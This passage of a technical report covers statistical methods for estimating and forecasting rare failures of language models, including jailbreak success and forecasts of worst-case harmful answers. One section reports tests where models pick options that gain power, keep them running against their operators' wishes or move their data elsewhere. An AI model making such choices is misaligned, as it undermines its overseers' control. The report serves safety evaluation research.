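### When Q misses a failure region

Suppose the model also fails on 2% of requests in Welsh, which make up 0.5% of ordinary use. These failures add 0.0001, so the true failure rate is 0.0002. If Q contains no Welsh requests, the estimate will stay at 0.0001 however many samples the evaluator takes, and its confidence interval will narrow around the wrong value. The formula is valid only if Q gives some probability to every request on which the model can fail.

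Giving Welsh requests a tiny probability under Q is hardly better than giving them none. If Q includes one Welsh request in 100,000, each Welsh failure has a weight of 0.005/0.00001 = 500. About 499 tests in 500 would find no Welsh failure and give an estimate of 0.0001. The remaining one would give about 0.05, which is 250 times too high. The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many tests is correct, but almost no single test gives the right answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that a Q can produce many more failures and still give a worse estimate.

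A common precaution, called defensive sampling, draws a fixed share of the requests, λ, from P, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and 10,000 requests, a Welsh failure has a weight of about 10 instead of 500, so finding one would add only about 0.001 to the estimate. However, 90% of such tests would still find no Welsh failures, so the evaluator still has to find missed regions some other way.

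### The Five-Nines experiment

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure how often language models get easy maths problems wrong. They took nine templates from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. One template gives the number of balls a juggler has, the fraction that are golf balls and the fraction of those that are blue, and asks how many blue golf balls there are. Every version was equally likely under P.

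The team tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used majority voting. A model answered each problem K times, with K between 4 and 24, and failed if the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie. Voting removes occasional mistakes but not consistent ones. If a model's wrong answers to a problem are all the same, a 10% error rate on single answers becomes a failure rate of about 1 in 16,000 when K is 16, while a 70% error rate becomes 97%.

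The remaining failures were highly concentrated. On the juggling template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. This is one of 31 possible fractions, so the model failed on those problems about 25 times as often as on the average version. On one of them, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures involved a ratio with one cup of water, which the model tried to convert into teaspoons.

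To find such patterns automatically, Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method*, which builds Q up over several rounds:

1. Start with a uniform Q, so that every value in every slot of the template is equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the votes and keep the failures. If there are none, leave Q unchanged and draw again.
3. Give each failure its weight, P/Q. For each slot, work out each value's share of the total weight.
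4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. After ten rounds, mix in some of P as a precaution and calculate the importance-sampling estimate.

In the juggling template, the fraction 2/7 starts with a probability of 3.2%. If it accounts for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, its probability rises to 11% after one round and 55% after ten. With λ = 0.1, the final test would use 2/7 in about half the problems, and each failure on those problems would count as 0.065 of a failure. The method is named after the quantity its updates reduce, which measures the distance between Q and the ideal distribution.

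Kim's team compared how many problems uniform sampling and their method needed for a confidence interval of the same width. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template with 16 votes. With four votes on the same template, the reduction was only 1.06-fold because most of the failures were scattered slips. Most reductions in the study were more than twofold, but those for gpt-oss-20b never exceeded sevenfold.

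These are best cases, since the team reported only the most efficient settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repeated tests. They could check the intervals because they had already collected answers to every version of each problem. Someone evaluating a new model wouldn't know the true rate, so they couldn't tell which settings to trust.

The estimates themselves were precise enough to separate models that all looked nearly perfect. On a template about the length of a fish, with 16 votes, the failure rates were:

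| Model | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning) | 0.0254% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.0328% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.0614% | 3.2 |

All three models have accuracy above 99.9%, yet Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. The 99% intervals for these two models are far apart.

Despite the paper's title, the lowest failure rate measured was 0.017%, or 3.8 nines, which is not close to five nines. The gap between three and five nines is two orders of magnitude (1,000 failures versus 10 in a million queries), not one, as Kim and colleagues describe it.

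The models may have reached five nines on some templates the team left out. Nine of the 27 model-template pairs produced no failures, so the cross-entropy method had no data to fit. For pairs like these, the team gives an upper bound of 0.00053%, or 5.3 nines. The bound assumes a million independent draws, but the draws reused stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so it is probably too low. At exactly five nines, a round of 100,000 problems would contain one failure on average, and the evaluator would have to do most of the ordinary sampling that the method is meant to avoid.

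The experiment also didn't involve safety. Each maths problem has a known answer and a known probability, whereas a judge has to decide whether a completion is harmful, and nobody knows exactly how likely users are to send each request. Chatbots usually give one answer instead of taking a vote, and Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings in that case. The lesson most likely to carry over is that a reliable model's remaining failures can be concentrated in a few kinds of request, and developers could then fix those failures.

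### Rare responses to one prompt

A model can also fail on a familiar request because it happens to generate an unusual response. The quantity to estimate is then the elicitation probability, and importance sampling applies to responses instead of requests. P is now the model, and Q is an altered version that gives harmful answers more often.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of that 74% may be false alarms, since the judge had 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each request. But the same judge flagged at least one answer for only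 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its false-positive rate on that model's answers must have been very low for most requests.

Angell and colleagues could use importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 responses, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. They checked the estimates against counts from 10,000 responses and excluded requests for which the count was zero. At a probability of 0.0001, that count would average one, so the check provides little evidence about estimates of lower probabilities. The estimated probability also often shifted by several orders of magnitude when another model reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective.

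Long responses make the weights unstable. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model generates one at a time. The weight P/Q is therefore also a product, so small differences between P and Q compound with each token. If Q gives every token in a 200-token response a probability 5% lower than P does, the response has a weight of about 28,500.

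Yang and colleagues train an altered model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it for moving too far from the original at each token. They tested this on more than 300 events with independently calculated probabilities, using two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ that depended on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting, even with training included. After training, estimates for GPT-2 based on 128 responses each were within about 1.2 nines of the truth 95% of the time. That is precise enough to distinguish five nines from eight, but not seven from eight. Unlike the method used by Angell's team, this one needs no initial examples of the failure, but it requires access to the model's internal weights, so outside evaluators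 of a closed model couldn't use it without the developer's help.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as an outcome gets closer to failure, such as the strain on a beam. Suppose one outcome in ten passes a low threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on until the ninth threshold, which is failure. The probability of failure is then

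0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 = 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

An evaluator might start with 1,000 random samples and set the first threshold so that 100 of them pass. They discard the other 900 and copy the 100 that passed until there are 1,000 samples again. They then make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would take it below the threshold. This produces 1,000 varied samples that all pass the first threshold, and the evaluator repeats the process for the next threshold.

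Each step estimates a probability of about 0.1, which is easy with 1,000 samples. If the samples at each threshold were independent, the final estimate would have a relative standard error of about 28%, or 0.12 nines. Plain counting would need about 12 billion samples to match that precision. The copies are never fully independent, and each one takes many changes to produce, so the actual reduction in computation is smaller, but it can still be very large.

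Engineers call a common version of this method subset simulation. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) gives a typical probability of 0.1 or more for each step. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, explain that when failures occur in several separate regions, the samples can become trapped near one region, and the estimate then leaves out the others. In the earlier example, if dose requests scored higher than Welsh ones at the first threshold, every surviving sample might be about doses. To prevent this, Kanjilal and Bect choose thresholds that keep samples heading in several directions.

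A suitable score is often hard to find for language models. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data, a yes-or-no outcome that doesn't show which runs came close. The ideal score would be the probability that a partly finished run will end in failure. But at the start of a run, that probability is the failure rate the evaluator is trying to find.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals inside the model to score roughly how likely an unfinished response is to end in failure. The method generates many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished responses by score. Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and only two look dangerous. The method might continue with 50 copies from the dangerous group and 50 from the safe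 group. The dangerous group's total weight has to stay at 0.02, so each of its copies would have a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of those copies ended in harmful answers and no others did, the estimated failure rate would be 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

Liu's team proves that this estimate is unbiased no matter how the responses are grouped, so a poor score makes the result noisier but doesn't shift its average. The method also works without an altered model. *SCARCE* (2026) applies subset simulation to a different quantity, the probability of a jailbreak across a whole deployment under stated assumptions about attackers.

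### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

Much of this work tries to estimate how often a model would do something that it never did in testing, because a change in its inputs could make that behaviour much more common. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simplified case of this problem with three tiny transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They estimated how often each model would choose one particular token as its next output.

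Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as computer code or Spanish text. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Plain counting would nearly always return zero with that budget.

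Two of their methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately, based on how much that token tends to raise the model's score for the target. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, favouring those with high scores, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The token-by-token method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations matter more in larger models.

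The other two methods work with *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally before it produces an output, instead of searching for inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and it did barely better than giving the same answer for every target. The more successful one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

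For example, suppose the target appears only when both parts have unusual values, and each part has an unusual value once in 10,000 inputs. The 65,536 activations would contain six or seven unusual values of each part, probably never together. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations would have both, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸. This is correct if the parts are independent, too low if their unusual values occur together more often than by chance, and too high if they do so less often.

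In Wu and Hilton's tests, both search methods beat QLD. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that use activations, because a search fails if it can't find an input that produces the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the output's probability by treating all outputs as equally likely.

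### Splitting applied to activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use multilevel splitting, which avoids both the search for inputs and QLD's way of combining parts. They fit a probability distribution to 65,536 recorded activations and start with 2,000 samples. They rank samples by the target's score minus that of the highest-scoring alternative, and the event occurs when this difference is above zero. At each threshold, they keep the top 40% of samples, copy them, and make 900 attempts to move each copy. Because each threshold keeps 40% of samples, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 thresholds.

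The method's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real one far from the average, where there is little data. On the hardest type of input, its estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for 1 of 12 targets. When Parulekar and Liu replaced their distribution with a bell curve, which makes extreme values rarer, this rose to 11 of 12. This is a large difference, even for so few targets. The method may also sample activations that no input could produce.

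Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal these errors, because an evaluator could get nearly the same answer five times and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. In a separate check with five runs per target, the estimates typically varied by no more than 0.1 nines between runs. Between targets, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 nines.

### Scoring the estimates

A useful score for estimates of rare-event probabilities has to depend on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability. Squared error, the usual choice, depends on the difference between them, so it can give a good estimate and a very bad one the same score. If the true rate is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 10% too high, the squared error is 10⁻¹². It is also about 10⁻¹² when the true rate is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 1,000 times too high.

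Wu and Hilton used a version of the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − log r − 1,

with a natural logarithm. It is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more than overestimates. It is also a *proper* scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting their honest average. Suppose an evaluator thinks that rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ are equally likely. The average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, gives the right expected number of failures, and it also minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Squared error in nines isn't proper, because it would reward the evaluator for reporting 10⁻⁶, which is five times too low.

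The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and search methods return zero whenever they find no example. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that replaced zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Their alternative, the shifted-power loss, adds a tiny constant that keeps the penalty for zero finite. It also has a setting, α, for the relative cost of underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs the same as one ten times too high. At α = 2 it costs about five times as much, as with the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 3 it costs 100 times as much. This table compares the losses for a true rate of 10⁻⁷:

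| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-power (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too high | 10⁻⁸ | 5.9 | 59 |
| 10 times too high | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too low | 10⁻¹⁴ | 992 | 58 |
| Zero | 10⁻¹⁴ | Infinite | 334 |

Squared error penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly as much as an estimate of zero. The shifted-power loss gives an estimate of zero a heavy but finite penalty, whose size depends on the constant the researchers choose.

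Without Wu and Hilton's adjustment, their search methods went from best to worst because they returned zero so often. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published code for QLD, which improved its results. The contest was then between QLD and splitting, and the winner depended on α. These are their average losses, where lower is better:

| Layers in the model | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
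|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low, and these account for most of its score at α = 2. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might therefore prefer QLD, since an underestimate could lead to a harmful release. Someone choosing which of 1,000 possible failures to investigate might prefer splitting, because too many false alarms would waste their time. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster.

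QLD's overestimates are a side effect of its assumptions, and another model might not produce them. An evaluator could instead multiply a less biased estimate by a safety factor, but the factor would have to exceed 1,000, or three nines, to cover splitting's worst errors.

The comparison is least certain for the rarest events. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce the target about four times, so the estimate treated as the true probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5.

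### From tiny transformers to deployed models

These tests of search and activation methods used models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. QLD's assumption of independence and the distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted may not hold in a large model. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and don't claim that the method can certify a model as safe.

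A single output token is also a poor proxy for a harmful answer. A developer could block a dangerous token, but real harm usually takes a long response or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest defining more complex events by having a second model answer a yes-or-no question about the output. But this second model would be a judge, and its false alarms would probably far outnumber real cases of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

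The hardest requirement to meet is a known input distribution. Importance sampling over requests requires the probability of each request under P, and nobody knows these probabilities for the public's use of a chatbot. An evaluator could generate the requests with a language model, since the probability of each generated request can be computed, but the estimated failure rate would then apply to simulated users rather than real ones.

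The methods that sample responses avoid this problem because the tested model supplies the probability of each response. However, they cover only one prompt at a time, so an evaluator would still have to test many prompts before claiming anything about untested prompts.

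## Forecasting the worst cases in a larger deployment

A test of 1,000 prompts will usually miss a failure that only one prompt in 100,000 can cause. But some of the 1,000 may come close to causing it, and these near misses help to predict the worst cases in a larger sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst cases among 10,000 to 90,000. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time, and extrapolated from the ten highest values. Unlike importance sampling, this method does not require examples of the failures themselves.

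### Three kinds of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n prompts, or queries:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

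A deployment can look safe on one measure and dangerous on another. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query comes near the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. A developer worried about a single catastrophic answer needs the aggregate risk, while one looking for a prompt that people could share and reuse would care more about the other two measures.

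All three depend on the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries roughly estimates Q(100) and Q(1,000), but a forecast for 100,000 queries requires Q(100,000).

### The line through the highest scores

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

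with natural logarithms. This is the complementary log-log of 1 − p with its sign reversed. The score is −2.22 when p is 0.0001 and 0.37 when p is 0.5, and it rises without limit as p approaches 1. A straight line in the score can therefore never predict a probability above 100%.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, which differ in how quickly larger values become rare. In the Gumbel type, the share of values above a level falls exponentially as the level rises. In the Fréchet type it falls more slowly, and in the Weibull type the values have an upper limit.

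Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. They argue by analogy with training, where a model's loss, the negative log-probability of the correct text, falls as a power law in the amount of computation. Picking the highest-scoring of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p might fall as a power law in n. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

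A Gumbel distribution has a location μ and a scale β. For a high score x, the share of queries that score above x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β),

because 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

log S(x) = ax + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β.

Writing Q(n) as a score, the share of queries above it is 1/n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a = μ + β log n.

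The paper's equation 5 has log n − b where the formula here has log n + b. The minus sign doesn't follow from equation 4 and reverses the sign of μ, so it is probably a typo. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the method with the correct sign.

To find a and b, Jones and colleagues rank the evaluation queries by score. In a set of 1,000, roughly one query in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top one, two in 1,000 at least as high as the second, and so on. They use least squares to fit a line to the logarithms of these shares for the ten highest scores, then extend the line.

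### A worked example

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a reduction of a quarter. If the line holds, every further tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p by another quarter:

| Queries (n) | −ln p | Score | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
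| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A straight line in log p would instead have predicted 10% for 100,000 queries and 100% for a million. In this example, β is 0.125 and μ is −2.80. With the sign error in equation 5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 98.6%, and the line would not pass through the two points that define it.

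The same line gives the other two risks. About one query in 6.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the riskiest 1% would produce 0.54 failures on average. That gives a 42% chance of at least one failure, even though the worst query would fail only about 2% of the time.

### Results for dangerous information

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each evaluation set, which treats −log p as log-normal, and extrapolated from the curve's mean and standard deviation.

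They measured errors in factors of ten, so an error of 1 is the same as one nine:

| Forecast | Average error, line through the tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share above a threshold, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| At least one failure, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst query, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
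| Share above a threshold, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a forecast meant to inform a release decision. However, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2,500-fold. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights the better result that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. But a deployment of 90,000 includes nearly all the queries about a substance, so each combination of substance and model could provide only one such test.

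The line through the tail was more accurate with larger evaluation sets. Its average worst-query error fell from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.3. The line had only a modest advantage with 100 queries.

The advantage was much larger for behaviour frequency, where the log-normal forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 4,500 on average. In these tests, very few evaluation queries exceeded the threshold, which ranged from 10% to 90%, so a small error in the slope of the tail can change the predicted frequency enormously. Averaging the line's forecasts over many random evaluation sets halved its error to 0.4, so much of the error in a single forecast comes from which queries are in the set.

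The deployments used to measure aggregate risk ranged from 10,000 to 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues sampled them all with replacement from the same 100,000 queries, so the largest deployments repeated queries and could not include one worse than the worst of those 100,000. This makes the measured risk slightly too low.

They also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, a cheap one that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better queries. Choosing by forecast identified the model that would find the riskier query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two models' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast choice was right 79% of the time.

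### Results for power-seeking and other misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary use, in which a developer adapts a model to a particular job with a system prompt, or standing instructions. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model then answered two-choice questions in which one option would give it more power, keep it running against its operators' wishes or move its data elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it picked the misaligned option.

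The worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But on many questions, some system prompt in the evaluation set already made the misaligned option more likely than not, which left less to forecast. On the remaining questions, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. When Jones and colleagues combined answers across sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's quiz answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

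### Are ten points enough?

The line through the tail underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous information 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Both methods forecast Q(n), the level that one query in n exceeds. The worst of n random queries exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would underestimate the worst query 63% of the time, not half the time as Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would. The 34% figure suggests that the fitted lines tend to be too steep or too high.

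Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this bias to two causes. The highest score in a set of 1,000 is on average rarer than the fitting formula assumes. The method also fits the logarithm of the share to the score, instead of the score to the logarithm, which makes the forecast rise faster as n grows. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a ten-point forecast for a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation set will on average equal the expected worst score in a deployment 460 times larger. In the worked example, the average worst score among 100,000 queries would correspond to a probability of 2.7%, but the forecasts would average about 5%.

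This bias is easy to remove. Schwarzer and Niekum show that it disappears if the evaluator fits the scores to their expected positions. For the i-th highest of m scores, that position is

1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/m,

and the evaluator reads the line at 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for a deployment of n queries.

Random error is harder to remove. For a deployment 20 times larger than the evaluation set, the correction reduces the mean squared error by about a third, and no similar method that uses only the top ten scores could reduce it by much more than half. If the worst query in such a deployment had a true probability of 1%, then with the slope in the worked example, forecasts one standard deviation below and above the average would be about 0.3% and 6%.

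Ten points are also too few to show whether the tail is straight. Statisticians describe a tail's shape with a *tail index*, which is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. Tails with indices of 0.3 and −0.3 could both pass through the same two points as the worked example, but the first would put the worst of 100,000 queries at 29% and the second at 0.4%. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives a standard formula for the error in estimating the index. With ten points, the standard error is about 0.3, so an evaluator could hardly tell these cases apart.

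Zhou's experiments suggest that checking the tail's shape takes far more data. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. After Zhou converted the toxicity scores to logits, the top 1% had nearly Gumbel tails for all four models tested, which somewhat supports Jones and colleagues' assumption. However, Zhou measured the toxicity of single responses rather than elicitation probabilities, and the estimated index changed with the threshold used.

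A developer can test the forecasts on existing data. With 10,000 evaluation queries, for instance, they could draw 100 at random, forecast the worst of the other 9,900, and repeat this many times. They should also refit the line to the top 20 and top 50 scores. If the forecast changes a lot, the tail is probably curved or the top ten are too noisy.

### Has the evaluation set reached the tail?

The evaluation set may not contain the most dangerous kind of query. A kind that makes up 0.1% of use will be absent from 37% of evaluation sets of 1,000 queries but will appear about 90 times in a deployment of 90,000. When it is absent from the evaluation set, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

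Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates on real prompts. They used conversations from WildChat, a public collection, that its moderation data marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 prompts by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is not the same as a harmful answer, but these results are a reason not to rely on the low share of underestimates in Jones and colleagues' tests, where one model wrote all the queries from a single set of instructions.

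A larger evaluation set doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. With a similar measure of offensive openings on one small model, forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the evaluation set were on average too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores have a practical maximum, so the worst cases level off while the line used to forecast them keeps rising.

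Splitting an evaluation set at random can't reveal a kind of query that the whole set lacks. Developers should therefore list the kinds they know about, such as languages, subjects and types of jailbreak, collect enough examples of each, and fit a separate line to each. If one line is much steeper than the others, a pooled forecast may miss it. This doesn't help with kinds of query that nobody has thought of.

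Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split training prompts into a small set and a large one, and fine-tune the model until its results on the small set predict its worst cases on the large one. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. However, training can reduce the forecast error without making the model safer. Some early training runs on WildChat prompts left the models unable to give usable replies, so the improved forecasts from those runs had little value. A gentler version of the training avoided this problem and still cut the squared error by a factor of three.

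### Do the queries come from the same distribution?

Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, but real users change their habits. Rewording alone can greatly change a request's elicitation probability. In one case from Angell and colleagues, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised it from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015.

Angell and colleagues also tested forecasts of the worst query, using estimates of the probability that a judge would call an answer harmful. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, and the 30% used for evaluation gave good predictions for the other 70%. This is an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and both contained versions of the same requests. A developer who wants to test forecasts for new requests should keep all versions of a request in the same group.

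Schwarzer and Niekum tested a harder case with the password game, drawing evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate tail probabilities directly in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, and they similarly stress that each estimate holds only for a stated distribution of prompts.

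One way to check the method is to fit the line to one month's queries and forecast the worst query of the next month. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release, so that the forecast reflects new evidence about how people use the model.

### Does the score measure harm?

For most of their tests on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes little computation. The true probability of a harmful answer may be much higher, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In the tests of behaviour frequency, they measured the probability of a key word given the words before it in that sentence. This is a realistic measure of risk only if attackers can write the start of the model's answer.

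A smaller test measured something closer to actual harm. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere, though a key word can also appear in a harmless answer. Worst-query forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 factors of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the evaluation set would remain the worst. (The paper gives the average absolute error as 17 percentage points in one place and 12 in another.) When no query in the evaluation set reached 50% but at least one in the deployment did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. The probabilities in this test were far higher than in the main tests, which makes small errors in factors of ten easier to achieve.

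Sampling also biases the estimates for the worst queries upward. Suppose that 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of 1%, and an evaluator samples 100 answers to each. By chance, the highest count will probably be five or six failures, so the worst query will seem to have a probability of 5% or 6%. The evaluator can correct this by sampling fresh answers to the top queries and using only the new counts.

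A judge's false alarms also distort the tail, because they can hide the small differences between queries that the line depends on. A developer should therefore have people check the flagged answers to the top queries, and see whether the automated score and the human-checked failure rate rank those queries in roughly the same order.

### Do attackers adapt?

The forecasts treat n queries as independent draws, but an attacker who finds a promising query will write more like it. In the worked example, 100,000 random queries have a worst-query risk of about 2%. If an attacker wrote only queries from the riskiest 0.1%, 100,000 of them would reach as far into the tail as 100 million random ones, and the forecast would be 19%. The attacker might also invent a kind of query that ordinary sampling would never produce, and the line can't be used to forecast the risk of such a query.

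Jones and colleagues limit their claims about misuse to attackers who don't adapt. To measure how much adaptation matters, a developer could let skilled testers revise their queries after seeing the model's answers, record the highest elicitation probability they reach after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, and compare it with the forecast for random queries. If the testers reach the forecast probability with a hundredth as many queries, the developer should use the forecast for 100 times the expected number of attacks. The developer should repeat the comparison as attackers improve.

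## Attack success when attackers try many times

ASR@N is the share of harmful goals that an attacker reaches within N attempts per goal. A single ASR@N value is only one point on a curve, and how steeply the curve climbs as N grows depends on how much the goals differ in difficulty.

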